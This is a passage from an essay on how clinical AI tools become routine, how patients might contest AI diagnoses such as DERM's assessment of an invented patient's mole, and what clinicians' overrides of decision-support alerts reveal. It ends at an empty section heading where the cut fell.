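The team reached this explanation by entering findings from earlier studies in a shared online spreadsheet and reasoning from them. May, who developed the model, was one of the five authors. The explanation is a plausible interpretation of existing research, and the team did not present it as a test of the model.

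The theory allows for later doubt through reflexive monitoring. Elwyn and colleagues distinguish formal from informal appraisal. Formal appraisal, such as a clinical trial, compares a practice with how it ought to work, while informal appraisal relies on how things turn out from day to day. They see a shift from formal to informal appraisal as an important sign that a practice has become routine. On this view, people always keep judging a system to some extent, but they stop doing so in ways that produce a written result others can act on.

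May, Finch and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding the implementation of complex interventions in health care*, also warn that a practice can become normal without being effective or of good quality. The history of CAD bears this out. A normal practice can also "de-normalise" when something better replaces it, when events disrupt it or when people gradually let it lapse.

### When one reading wins

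People may also stop discussing a technology because they have come to agree on what it is. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued this in a 1984 article on the social construction of technology, using the bicycle as their main example. In the 1870s and 1880s, athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because riding it took daring, while many women and older men saw a machine likely to injure them. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. It ends in closure, when the groups involved come to see the problem as solved.

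Closure can happen without anyone proving their case. Makers first offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, which didn't bother racing cyclists. Once riders won races on it, the racers accepted it as a way to go faster. Closure describes how people come to see a solution in the same way, whereas Callon's translation describes how they come to depend on the same solution.

SkinVision had not reached closure when Howe studied it. The company presented it as an early warning that would send people to the right doctor. One GP hoped a low rating could keep patients out of the consulting room, but another thought very anxious patients would still need to talk to someone. Several women under 30 saw the app as support if their GPs did not take them seriously, and one participant called it "a legitimacy vending machine".

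A large insurer decided that the app counted as basic care and started paying for it, although the Dutch agency that advises on basic coverage had given no formal opinion. By May 2024, more than 8 million people had access to it through their basic insurance. The Dutch dermatologists' association had set out the advantages and drawbacks of such apps but had not endorsed the way patients were using this one. If the payments continue, the insurers' view that the app is basic care may become accepted before the dermatologists reach a conclusion.

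People can also keep a settled interpretation of a system after whatever first enforced it is gone. Pinch retells a parable by the philosopher John Searle in which a tribe builds a stone wall around its village. The wall wears down to a line of stones, but people still treat it as a boundary. Hospital staff might similarly keep answering an alert before anything else, long after the software has stopped forcing them to.

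### Borrowed legitimacy

Howe explains embedding through legitimacy, which the organisation scholar Mark Suchman defined as the general assumption that something is proper or appropriate by a group's norms. Suchman considered being taken for granted the most powerful source of legitimacy: "If alternatives become unthinkable, challenges become impossible."

The GP's consultation suggests that a new tool can gain this legitimacy from older ones. Long familiarity with SkinVision cannot explain her behaviour, because researchers were only piloting it in general practice. Most GPs in the research said that its rating would not change their diagnosis. But medicine already tends to give measurements more weight than impressions, and this habit was part of what Star and Ruhleder call the installed base. Howe argues that the app's rating fitted the habit so well that it gained an unintended authority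 over the doctor's own judgement.

Similarly, some patients told the researchers that they did not trust the app and would always go to a doctor, but they visibly relaxed when it gave them a low rating. This makes surveys of trust a poor guide to how much a system affects people. It also suggests that Suchman's "impossible" is too strong, since these patients could easily state their objections, even though they didn't act on them in the moment.

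### When someone might notice again

If Star and Ruhleder are right, clinicians will start to question a system when it breaks down. They will notice an outage, but a diagnostic model can be wrong for years without interrupting anyone's work. CAD kept marking mammograms as usual even though it brought no benefit. The sepsis software in Henderson had not broken down either, and Hart found the problem only by examining the patient.

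May and colleagues' theory directs attention to appraisal, and the most obvious opportunities for it are scheduled, such as a trial or the review at the end of a pilot. If Elwyn and colleagues are right that appraisal shifts toward the informal, these opportunities become rarer as the system becomes more routine. Staff still appraise the system informally, but they can judge only what they see. A nurse who answers alerts learns that many of them are false, but receives no alert about the patients the system has missed.

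Pinch and Bijker's argument suggests that a system may also be contested when a group left out of the original agreement gains a say. SkinVision's algorithm does not work well on darker skin, and the company has dermatologists review photographs with low contrast. A user with dark skin could object that the app was designed for other people, even if it never crashed and its average accuracy was excellent. To press this objection, users need to know that others have the same problem.

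Formal appraisal did the most to expose the problem with CAD, since there was no dramatic breakdown and no excluded group spoke up. This only partly supports May and colleagues, because the people involved in a practice carry out reflexive monitoring, and the clinics that used CAD could not have seen the lack of benefit in their daily work. CAD is also only one case, and a system that annoyed its users more might well have had a different history.

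### Clinicians who keep adjusting

These explanations can make clinicians sound more passive than they are. In *Redefining intelligence* (2025), van Voorst found that dermatologists in the Netherlands keep double-checking an algorithm that rates photographs of moles. In pilot studies, the algorithm rarely missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. One dermatologist said his work really began when the rating was extremely high, because he then had to find out whether the alarm was valid or the system had "gone haywire". When he saw one such rating, he frowned, zoomed in on the photograph and said he wanted to see the patient before doing anything else. None of the doctors could explain how they knew when to disbelieve the algorithm.

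Van Voorst calls this "collaborative tinkering", building on Annemarie Mol and Jeannette Pols, who use "tinkering" for the way carers keep adjusting care until it suits a particular patient. Van Voorst argues that the algorithm adjusts too, because it learns from the doctors' feedback. That would not apply to the many diagnostic models that stay fixed after regulators clear them, where the doctors do all the adjusting.

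Others have found similar habits. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, and concluded that clinicians develop practical expertise by experimenting with a system. What people say in interviews may differ from what they do, as it did with Howe's GP. Nielsen and colleagues also discuss a 2022 study by Lebovitz and colleagues in which radiologists developed ways of interrogating AI results instead of simply trusting or rejecting them, though not all had the means to do this.

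Clinicians can watch a routine system's outputs closely and still take the system for granted. The Dutch dermatologist investigated high numbers but took a low number as confirmation when it agreed with his own view of a mole. This kind of checking will catch many false alarms but is unlikely to catch a cancer that he and the algorithm have both missed. It also doesn't address whether the department should be using the algorithm at all.

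Workarounds can hide a system's faults. Nielsen and colleagues cite research on "patchwork labour", the constant adjustment and maintenance workers do to make up for the gap between what a system is supposed to do and what it can do. The hospital staff who redirected lost patients were doing patchwork labour for the check-in kiosks. When staff fix every small failure themselves, managers think the system works, and there is no breakdown that might make people reconsider it.

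Van Voorst saw far less tinkering at a laboratory in Estonia, where an AI system searches blood samples for patterns linked to rare diseases. The staff agreed that AI should never work without human oversight, but they trusted every result. When van Voorst asked whether the system ever made mistakes, the head of the department laughed and said, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" At the one meeting van Voorst could attend, and in conversations over coffee, people treated the system's results as facts they could use in the next article or grant application.

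The laboratory does research, so its staff may behave differently from clinicians who are treating a patient. But unlike the dermatologists, who could look at the mole themselves, the staff used the Estonian system for a task no human had ever done. They also did not know how it worked or what data its developer had used to train it. A doctoral student had built it several years earlier with money from a pharmaceutical company. The company had asked for an algorithm to detect certain diseases for which it sold or was developing treatments. The system's current users seemed to have forgotten this or never to have known it, so they had no particular reason to ask which diseases it had been designed to leave out.

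## What information does an effective challenge need?

The staff of the Estonian laboratory did not know what data their system had learned from, so they would have struggled to challenge it even if they had wanted to. Patients usually know even less. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, the ethicists Ploug and Holm (2020) list what a patient would need to know to dispute an AI diagnosis.

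### From disagreeing to knowing

The argument begins with patients' existing rights to privacy and to protect themselves against harm and discrimination. A diagnosis that relies on AI may use private or inaccurate data, treat some groups unfairly or be wrong, so patients should be able to contest it. To contest it effectively, they must be able to do more than say "I disagree", and for that they need to know what the diagnosis is based on. The right to contest therefore implies a right to information, which hospitals and developers must be able to supply.

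Ploug and Holm define effective contestation as contesting a decision by demanding an adequate explanation. This definition of "effective" leaves out whether anyone has to act on the objection. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* warns that "information is not agency". Hart, the nurse in Henderson, knew exactly what was wrong with the instruction to give fluids but still needed a physician to change it.

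Ploug and Holm group the information a patient needs by what the patient might object to. A patient may object to the personal data the system used, which may be sensitive, outdated or incomplete, or to bias, which can come from the training data or from the people who labelled it. A patient may also doubt the system's performance. An error rate alone is not much help, because the patient cannot learn from it what the doctor should have considered. Ploug and Holm therefore add the main indicators behind the diagnosis, the alternatives, and the circumstances in which the diagnosis would be reconsidered. A patient may also object to how work is divided between the AI and the staff, since a doctor who only signs off a system's diagnoses may come to rely on it too much.

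### Thirteen answers for one patient

Grace, an invented patient, is 58 and has dark brown skin. A mole on her calf has grown over the past four months. Her GP refers her urgently to an English hospital that uses DERM, a real AI system that classifies magnified photographs of skin lesions. An assistant photographs the mole and leaves the skin type box blank. DERM classes the mole as benign, and the hospital discharges Grace without a doctor looking at the photograph.

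This could happen under current arrangements. NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on treatments and technologies, said in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that hospitals can use DERM while researchers gather more evidence. The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, says that DERM may discharge patients with benign lesions on its own, but that NICE recommends a dermatologist's review for patients with the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Grace has one of these skin types.

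The table lists Ploug and Holm's 13 items with the answers Grace might get. The figures come from *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023), a study of DERM at two NHS hospital trusts from July 2021 to October 2022.

| Dimension | What the patient can ask to know | Grace's answer | Could it change the outcome? |
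|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of personal data used | One magnified photograph | Yes, it shows that the growth played no part |
| Data | 2. Sources of the data | A phone with a special lens, at the clinic | Yes, if the assistant used the wrong lens or photographed the wrong mole |
| Bias | 3. Data that trained the system | The manufacturer would have to say | Unlikely on its own |
| Bias | 4. Who labelled the training data | The manufacturer would have to say | Unlikely on its own |
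| Bias | 5. Tests for bias | Results for 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types, including one confirmed cancer | Yes, as a reason for review |
| Performance | 6. How well the system performs | The later version referred all 248 confirmed cancers | No, this favours the system |
| Performance | 7. How testers measured this | By comparison with biopsies and dermatologists' opinions | Unlikely on its own |
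| Performance | 8. Key inputs behind the decision | Perhaps a map of the areas that mattered in the photograph | Seldom |
| Performance | 9. Alternatives and their probabilities | Scores for melanoma and other conditions, if the manufacturer releases them | Yes, if one fell just below its threshold |
| Performance | 10. What would lead to a new decision | Growth, bleeding or a change of colour | Yes, the mole has already grown |
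| Division of labour | 11. What the AI did | It classed the mole as benign and recommended discharge | Yes, together with item 12 |
| Division of labour | 12. What health professionals did | An assistant took the photograph | Yes, Grace can ask for a doctor |
| Division of labour | 13. Who is responsible | The hospital should be able to name someone | Only by telling her whom to approach |

The most useful answers are generally the easiest to supply. The clinic could provide items 1, 2 and 10 to 12 today from its own records and protocols, and could find much of items 5 to 7 in the published study. It would need to get the training data, and probably the scores, from the manufacturer.

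Items 1 and 10 give Grace her best argument. Growth is a well-known warning sign in a mole, and DERM assessed only the photograph. She might also ask why nobody recorded her skin type, since if they had, she should have gone to a dermatologist anyway. Recording skin type was optional in the study, and staff left it out for 3,808 of the 8,571 lesions (44%).

The answer on bias is weaker than it sounds because there was only one confirmed cancer on darker skin. DERM correctly referred it, but one cancer is far too few to show how many it would miss. Grace can argue that the hospital has little evidence about patients like her, which is a good reason for review even if DERM works equally well on all skin types.

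The general performance figures are much better. The later of two versions labelled 1,732 lesions benign, and none was a confirmed cancer, although 123 (7%) were premalignant or atypical. A dermatologist's opinion was enough to confirm a lesion as benign, so the study could have missed a cancer that both the system and the dermatologist classed as benign.

Item 12 mattered more with the earlier version. During the study, dermatologists working with the manufacturer checked every case that DERM marked for discharge. With the earlier version, they overturned 583 of 1,561 discharge recommendations, and 12 skin cancers were found among those patients. With the later version, they overturned 734 of 1,783, and no cancers were found. A patient who asks about performance therefore also needs to know which version assessed her.

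The list has at least two gaps. DERM is not meant for moles that a doctor has already biopsied, or moles under a nail or on the sole of the foot, but none of the 13 items covers whether the system was meant for this patient. If a surgeon had biopsied Grace's mole years ago, that alone would have been a reason to send her to a dermatologist. The list also leaves out the alert threshold. DERM's thresholds were set to catch at least 95% of melanomas, so someone had decided that missing up to one in 20 was acceptable.

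### What explanations of a model leave out

Most of the 13 items have little to do with how the model turns a photograph into a label. In 2020, Ploug and Holm presented contestability as a better account of what explainability should mean. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), they go further and argue that the usual explanation methods often give patients information they have not asked for.

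Ploug and Holm imagine what a patient might ask after a serious diagnosis. Does all the evidence point this way? What did the AI advise, and why did you follow it? Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest? My neighbour has the same symptoms, so why did her doctor tell her something else? Some patients want to know how certain the diagnosis is, some are surprised because they expected a different one, and some suspect that something has gone wrong. Ploug and Holm think this last group needs a way to contest the result as well as an explanation.

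A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, helps little with this. It might show Grace that one edge of the mole mattered, but not whether the system responded to its colour, its outline or a reflection. It would also not explain why the label was "benign" rather than "melanoma". Doctors usually reach a diagnosis by comparing possible explanations, so they can often say why they rejected one, but most AI systems make no such explicit comparison. The patient then hears a doctor's simplified account of a heat map that already simplifies the model.

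This is a problem for the 2020 list because current methods are least reliable at supplying two of its items, the key inputs behind a decision (item 8) and the alternatives (item 9). Grace loses little, because her case rests on the missing history and the blank box, but a patient with complete records would have much less to base a challenge on.

### Recourse and contestation

Research on explainable AI has focused more on recourse than on contestation. In recourse, a person accepts a decision and asks what to change to get a better one next time. Someone a system rates as at high risk of diabetes might ask how much weight to lose. In contestation, the person says that the decision was wrong. Grace, for example, wants a doctor to check whether the label on her mole is correct.

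*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines this difference formally. Its examples are loans, hiring and exam cheating, but the definitions also apply to Grace's case. Let y be 1 if her mole is cancerous and 0 if it is not. Let p(x) be the true probability of cancer given her features x, and let τ be the probability above which the hospital has chosen to refer patients. The system has only an estimate of p and a record of x that may contain mistakes.

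A decision is normatively contestable if it does not match the true outcome y, for example if Grace has cancer and the hospital discharged her. It is epistemically contestable if it does not match the decision that follows from the probability p(x) and the threshold τ. If Grace's features make cancer very unlikely but she has it anyway, her discharge is normatively contestable but epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside disputes about τ, so a patient who thinks the hospital tolerates too many missed cancers needs a different argument.

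Freiesleben and colleagues then ask what popular explanation methods can prove. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose DERM would have referred Grace if one edge of the mole had been slightly darker. If two such similar moles deserve the same label, the system must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the imaginary darker mole, and Grace's may really be benign. The paper shows that a counterfactual can establish an error somewhere near the person's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a system's behaviour around one case, can establish even less. It can show only that some nearby probability is off, perhaps not by enough to change any decision.

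Three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is disagreement among equally good models. Developers can usually use the same data to train many models that perform about equally well and differ only in details such as random starting values. Suppose ten such models assess Grace's photograph, and three would refer her while seven would discharge her. Seven are wrong if she should be referred, and three are wrong if she should be discharged, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Unless the hospital has reason to think its model is better than the others, Grace has a serious argument for review.

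A person can also show that the inputs were wrong and that correcting them changes the output. This requires access to the recorded data and a way to rerun the system. Or a person can point to facts that the system never considered. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence, and prove that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less, provided that the models make the best possible use of the evidence.

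Grace's growing mole is overruling evidence. Ploug and Holm's list covers only what the hospital has to tell Grace, so she also needs an opportunity to report the mole's growth. Medicine has an advantage over banking here because a biopsy can usually show whether a mole is cancerous, while a bank cannot find out at the time whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

### How much proof a patient needs

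Huang and Grote (2026) set a lower standard in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, though they count a demand for review as enough. The information has to show a serious possibility of error but doesn't have to prove that an error occurred.

A counterfactual can sometimes meet this standard. If a rejected job applicant learns that the system would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, that should be enough for a review. But many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and the applicant may hear only that another year of experience would have helped. Methods designed for recourse tend to pick changes that people can make, while challenges are often based on things they cannot change, such as race or sex.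 An organisation that expects a challenge also has a motive to pick a counterfactual that gives no grounds for one.

In Huang and Grote's medical example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be if he ate animal products. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual gives him grounds for a challenge only if he already knows about iron, anaemia and his own disorder. If his records contained a simple mistake, a counterfactual would reveal it only by luck. It would be much easier to show him the records and ask whether they were right.

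Their remedy is to let people ask the system a limited number of what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The limit makes it harder for someone to reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. This could work well for a risk score based on blood tests and age. It is harder to see how Grace would ask a what-if question about a photograph, except by having the clinic take another one. The Dutch patient whose SkinVision rating fell from high to low after a scab came off did something like this by accident.

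In medicine, the lower bar seems right for a patient like Grace. The time a dermatologist spends on a second look is a small burden compared with a missed melanoma, and the review can produce the evidence needed to overturn the decision. The burden would be harder to ignore if most discharged patients asked for a second look, since hospitals use DERM partly to save dermatologists' time.

### When a clinician decides with a model's advice

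Huang and Grote assume that the decision is fully automated, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. A clinician who decides with a model's advice may make a bad decision despite a sound prediction, or compensate for a bad prediction. A patient who proves that the model was wrong therefore hasn't yet shown that the clinician's decision was wrong. Huang and Grote set this problem aside, saying it needs its own paper, although it arises in most of the clinical decision support in hospitals.

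Ploug and Holm's items 11 and 12 partly address this problem because they identify what the AI and the staff each did, but they do not show how much weight the clinician gave the AI's advice. The questions in the 2025 paper cover this, although the clinician may not know the answer. If the GP's patient had asked whether the SkinVision rating had led to the decision to remove the probable wart, the GP would presumably have said no and believed it.

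Some designs might make clinical reasoning easier to question. In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a system for psychiatric follow-up that assesses depression, anxiety, stress and sleep separately before combining the results, and keeps the evidence and disagreements visible. Twenty-two clinicians compared it with a simpler system and rated it higher for giving them grounds to challenge its judgements. These ratings do not show that clinicians would challenge more outputs on a busy day, or that their patients would learn about the disagreements.

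### Objections to the thirteen items

*Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* describes focus groups in which physicians worried that this much information would overwhelm patients and that mandatory disclosure would mean more paperwork. Many patients are not interested in it. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools did not concern him, but another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

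Ploug and Holm reply that staff need to volunteer only the fact that an AI system gave advice and the professional used it, and that everything else can wait until a patient asks. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes something similar, with a one-sentence notice, a 30-second summary of the system's purpose and limits, and further detail for those who want it. This keeps the volume of information manageable, but does less for patients who would have good grounds for a challenge but do not know what to ask. The one-sentence notice would be too short for Grace, who might never mention the growth if nobody told her that the system had analysed only a photograph.

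Another objection is that nobody asks doctors for this much information. Critics quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* point out that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works, and that a leaflet listing a drug's side effects is normally enough. Ploug and Holm agree that doctors can also be biased and opaque, and say patients should be able to contest doctors' diagnoses too. They say this requires different information, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. They do not specify what that information would be, so they have not yet shown that their approach treats doctors and AI equally. However, most of the information they ask for about AI is closer to a drug leaflet than to an explanation of how the system works.

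Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, takes the comparison further and argues that clinicians have no moral duty to tell patients about decision-support systems. Doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, textbooks and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to disclose these. If a system is unsafe or biased, the hospital should fix it or stop using it. Telling patients may only help the hospital avoid blame when something goes wrong.

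The warning about blame is a good one. But unlike a textbook's general advice, a model's result concerns one patient and may rest on a mistake that only she can spot. Hatherley considers arguments from risk, the right to refuse AI, informed consent and autonomy, but not the argument that patients need to know about a system to contest it. The proposed alternative also depends on institutions finding the faults, and clinics had been using CAD for years before a large study found no benefit. Hatherley's argument covers only systems that assist clinicians, so it would not apply to one that discharges Grace without a doctor.

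The last objection is that understandable systems are less accurate. It would be serious if patients had to be able to follow every step of a calculation, because that would rule out deep learning. Ploug and Holm answer that their list requires much less, mainly facts about how developers built and tested the system, and that the costs come from record-keeping and staff training. This reply is convincing, because Grace could have nearly everything in the table without any change to DERM. Items 8 and 9 are difficult because a hospital may be unable to answer them well, however accurate its system is.

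### When staff no longer register the AI

Everything on the list depends on knowing that AI was used. Staff have to volunteer that fact, and someone who has stopped noticing a system cannot be relied on to mention it. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* notes that patients may not ask about AI because it does not occur to them that anyone used it, and that clinicians may be unaware of its contribution because they do not fully understand their own tools. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that patients rarely hear about it when AI contributes materially to a finding. A legal duty to disclose, such as the one *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* describes in Italy, has the same problem if it relies on clinicians to remember that they used AI.

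Ploug and Holm's framework assumes that the professional knows the AI gave advice and can pass that information on. It does not deal with embedded systems whose role staff may not notice. A radiologist, for example, may see only a worklist that software has already put in order. Staff could then answer items 11 and 12 honestly but incorrectly. The patient would have no reason to doubt the answers, and so would not go on to ask about bias or performance.

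A hospital could notify patients automatically instead of relying on staff to remember. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which concerns autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that patients should receive a plain notice even if they already suspect that a computer was involved. It suggests a sentence in the local language or a simple sign on a phone screen. The software that produces Grace's discharge letter could add such a sentence, which would then appear whether or not anyone at the clinic was thinking about DERM.

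Patients can also stop noticing a standard sentence. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, cite research in which people gave informed consent out of habit, without reflection. Patients could easily read "We used AI to assess your mole" with as little thought. Grace would have more reason to stop and reply if the letter said that the system had assessed only a photograph, that no doctor had seen it, and that she should call if the mole had grown.

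## What does a clinician's override achieve?

If Grace rang the clinic, a dermatologist might look at the photograph, disagree with DERM and book a biopsy. That would be an override, and clinicians override software often. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that two hospitals in Saudi Arabia had 4,446,730 alerts for 5,114,310 prescribed medications, and that staff overrode 95% of the alerts. If each override were a considered objection, the hospitals would have had over four million expert judgements about their software.

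### How software handles an override

Most research on overrides concerns medication alerts like these, which typically apply fixed rules about allergies, doses and drug combinations and are not AI. Hospitals can present an AI model's output in the same ways. The table shows typical arrangements, though these vary between hospitals.

| Form | What the clinician must do to refuse | What the software can record | Who is likely to learn of it |
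|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | At most, that the score was on the screen | Nobody |
| Dismissible alert | Close it | The user, the time and the dismissal | An analyst who searches the log |
| Alert that demands a reason | Choose a reason from a menu or type one | The reason as well | An analyst, and perhaps colleagues who open the record |
| Block | Get agreement from someone else, such as a supervisor or pharmacist | The request and the decision | The person who has to agree, immediately |

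Sources define "hard stop" differently. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, it is any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* uses the term for a block that stops the order altogether or lets it through only after a substantial step, such as a call to a pharmacist. The North Carolina study also describes pre-filled defaults, such as an order form that already contains a three-day supply of opioids. A doctor who types a different number has overridden the default, but the software may record only an ordinary prescription.

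A block guarantees that somebody hears the objection, but it can be dangerous when time is short. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that was nearly a full block and seriously delayed patients' treatment. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) summarises research that found hard stops often lead to unsafe workarounds, whereas asking clinicians to briefly justify an override has reduced inappropriate prescribing. Quieter designs, however, can go unheeded. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not.

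Asking clinicians why they overrode an alert produces useful information only if the menu contains the right reasons. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It fired 1,243 times, and users overrode it 742 times (60%). They could choose from five responses: repeat the measurement, review the chart, discuss the matter with the patient, order a different dose, or "other". The first three, all reasons for not acting yet, accounted for 650 of the 742 overrides (88%). The menu had no option for a doctor who thought the advice was wrong. Some doctors wrote this in the comment box, but a manager who saw only the counts would have concluded that hardly anyone disagreed.

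### What an override rate leaves out

The most widely quoted figures come from *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies of medication alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Clinicians most often explained an override by saying that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

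A high override rate means little unless we know how many of the alerts were right. Suppose software raises 1,000 alerts and 100 of them are right. Three clinicians could each override 900 alerts but differ widely in how many of the right ones they override.

| Clinician | Wrong alerts overridden | Right alerts overridden | Override rate | Share of overrides that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
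| Judges every alert correctly | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% | 100% |
| Dismisses nine in ten without reading them | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% | 90% |
| Misjudges every right alert | 800 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 90% | 89% |

The last column matters because researchers often try to improve on the raw override rate by asking how many overrides were justified. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors typically checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. But a clinician who overrode every alert without reading it would have 90% of those overrides judged justified if 90% of the alerts were wrong. The useful measure is how often clinicians follow correct alerts, which reviewers cannot calculate from a sample of overrides alone.

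Fewer than one alert in ten may be right. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that reviewers found only 28 of 382 medication alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. But if 7.3% were typical, a doctor with perfect judgement would override almost 93% of alerts.

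Low override rates are just as ambiguous. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a rate near zero may mean clinicians accept every output uncritically, but it may also mean the model is accurate, the cases are easy or the workflow gives them no chance to disagree.

### Fatigue or feedback?

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, where too many unhelpful alerts make clinicians pay less attention to all of them. The Saudi hospitals' software raised 323 alerts for every 100 medications doctors ordered for inpatients, so probably no one read every alert carefully. The danger is that clinicians will also override the few alerts that matter. When reviewers at the hospitals assessed a sample of overrides, they most often judged them inappropriate when the alert was for a drug allergy, where a mistake can cause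 anything from hives to anaphylactic shock.

Sending fewer and better alerts may reduce fatigue, but it does not ensure that clinicians will follow the good ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had screened out unimportant drug-interaction alerts, and their clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. Researchers also reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 158 of the 496 inappropriate. Some of these involved drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure.

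Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, see an override as expert feedback rather than a failure. They think this feedback could train the system, much as developers train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers. They all work at Altitude, a company in the field, so they have a commercial interest in this idea.

In one example, software recommends that a patient with heart failure start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started anyone on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. A third clinician, who accepts 95% of recommendations, accepts this one by default. Only the first clinician's response is much evidence of whether the advice was good, but a simple count would treat all three equally, as two votes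 for the advice and one against.

Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides by cause. If the clinician has information that the system lacks, the system needs more data. Hart's refusal may have been of this kind, if the sepsis software had no record of the dialysis. A clinician who has the same information and still disagrees provides the best reason to revise the recommendation. Overrides made for lack of time should be discarded as feedback. When a hospital protocol conflicts with the recommendation, the system should account for the protocol. If the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to follow the advice, the clinician needs support and the recommendation should stay.

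Their model gives the probability that a clinician prefers another action, *a′*, to the recommendation, *r*:

P(*a′* preferred to *r*) = σ(β(κ) × [R(*s*, *a′*, *c*) − R(*s*, *r*, *c*)])

R is the value of an action for a patient in state *s* under payment and organisational arrangements *c*, and σ converts the difference in value into a probability. The system weights the clinician's choice by β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, where κ is the clinician's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, so it learns more from more capable clinicians.

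This weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override good advice because they lack the skill to carry it out. A system that counted every response equally would stop giving the advice. If the 35 have a capability of 0.2 and the other 15 have a capability of 0.9, then with β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the weighted overrides total 10.5 and the weighted acceptances total 15, so the system keeps the advice. Raising β₀ to 0.5 changes the totals to 24.5 and 21, and the system drops it. Singh and colleagues describe their framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but in this simplified version the result depends on constants that someone has to choose.

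The system's estimate of clinicians' capability is a bigger worry, because it depends partly on how well the current model predicts their choices. Clinicians who often disagree with the model look less capable, even when they are right. A nurse who overrode every instruction to give routine fluids to dialysis patients might get a low score for it. Singh and colleagues also propose showing supervisors where each clinician's skills fall short. Clinicians who knew this might well accept advice they doubted.

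### What the feedback would have to include

Singh and colleagues recognise the circularity and want to check the model against what happened to patients. This requires the software to record what the clinician did instead of following the advice, and to link that decision to the patient's later results.

Even complete records would be hard to interpret. If a doctor overrides a sepsis alert, withholds treatment and the patient recovers, the alert may have been wrong, or the patient may have had sepsis and recovered without treatment. If the doctor follows the alert and the patient recovers, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may not have had sepsis. To judge the advice, someone has to estimate what would have happened under the other decision.

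Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors did not won't show what an override achieves, because doctors usually have reasons for treating patients differently. Statisticians can match patients who were equally likely, based on their records, to get the recommended treatment, and Singh and colleagues consider methods like this essential. But nobody can match patients on facts missing from the records, and many of the most valuable overrides depend on such facts.

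A system that learns from overrides can also remove the evidence of its own mistakes. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation that has taught its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override referral advice, so the system offers it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, but the advice has disappeared, so there are no more overrides to study and the low override rate makes everything look fine. To catch this, someone has to track the recommendations that the system has stopped making.

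Singh and colleagues had not yet published any tests of their predictions, and their experience comes from one platform for chronic disease, where clinicians see the same patients for months or years. Emergency departments rarely follow patients for that long. The interpretation of overrides as feedback is persuasive about what they could reveal, but the blood pressure alert and the Saudi records, which contain no reason for 37.7% of the overrides, suggest that many hospitals do not collect the information required to learn from them.

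### When clinicians follow wrong advice

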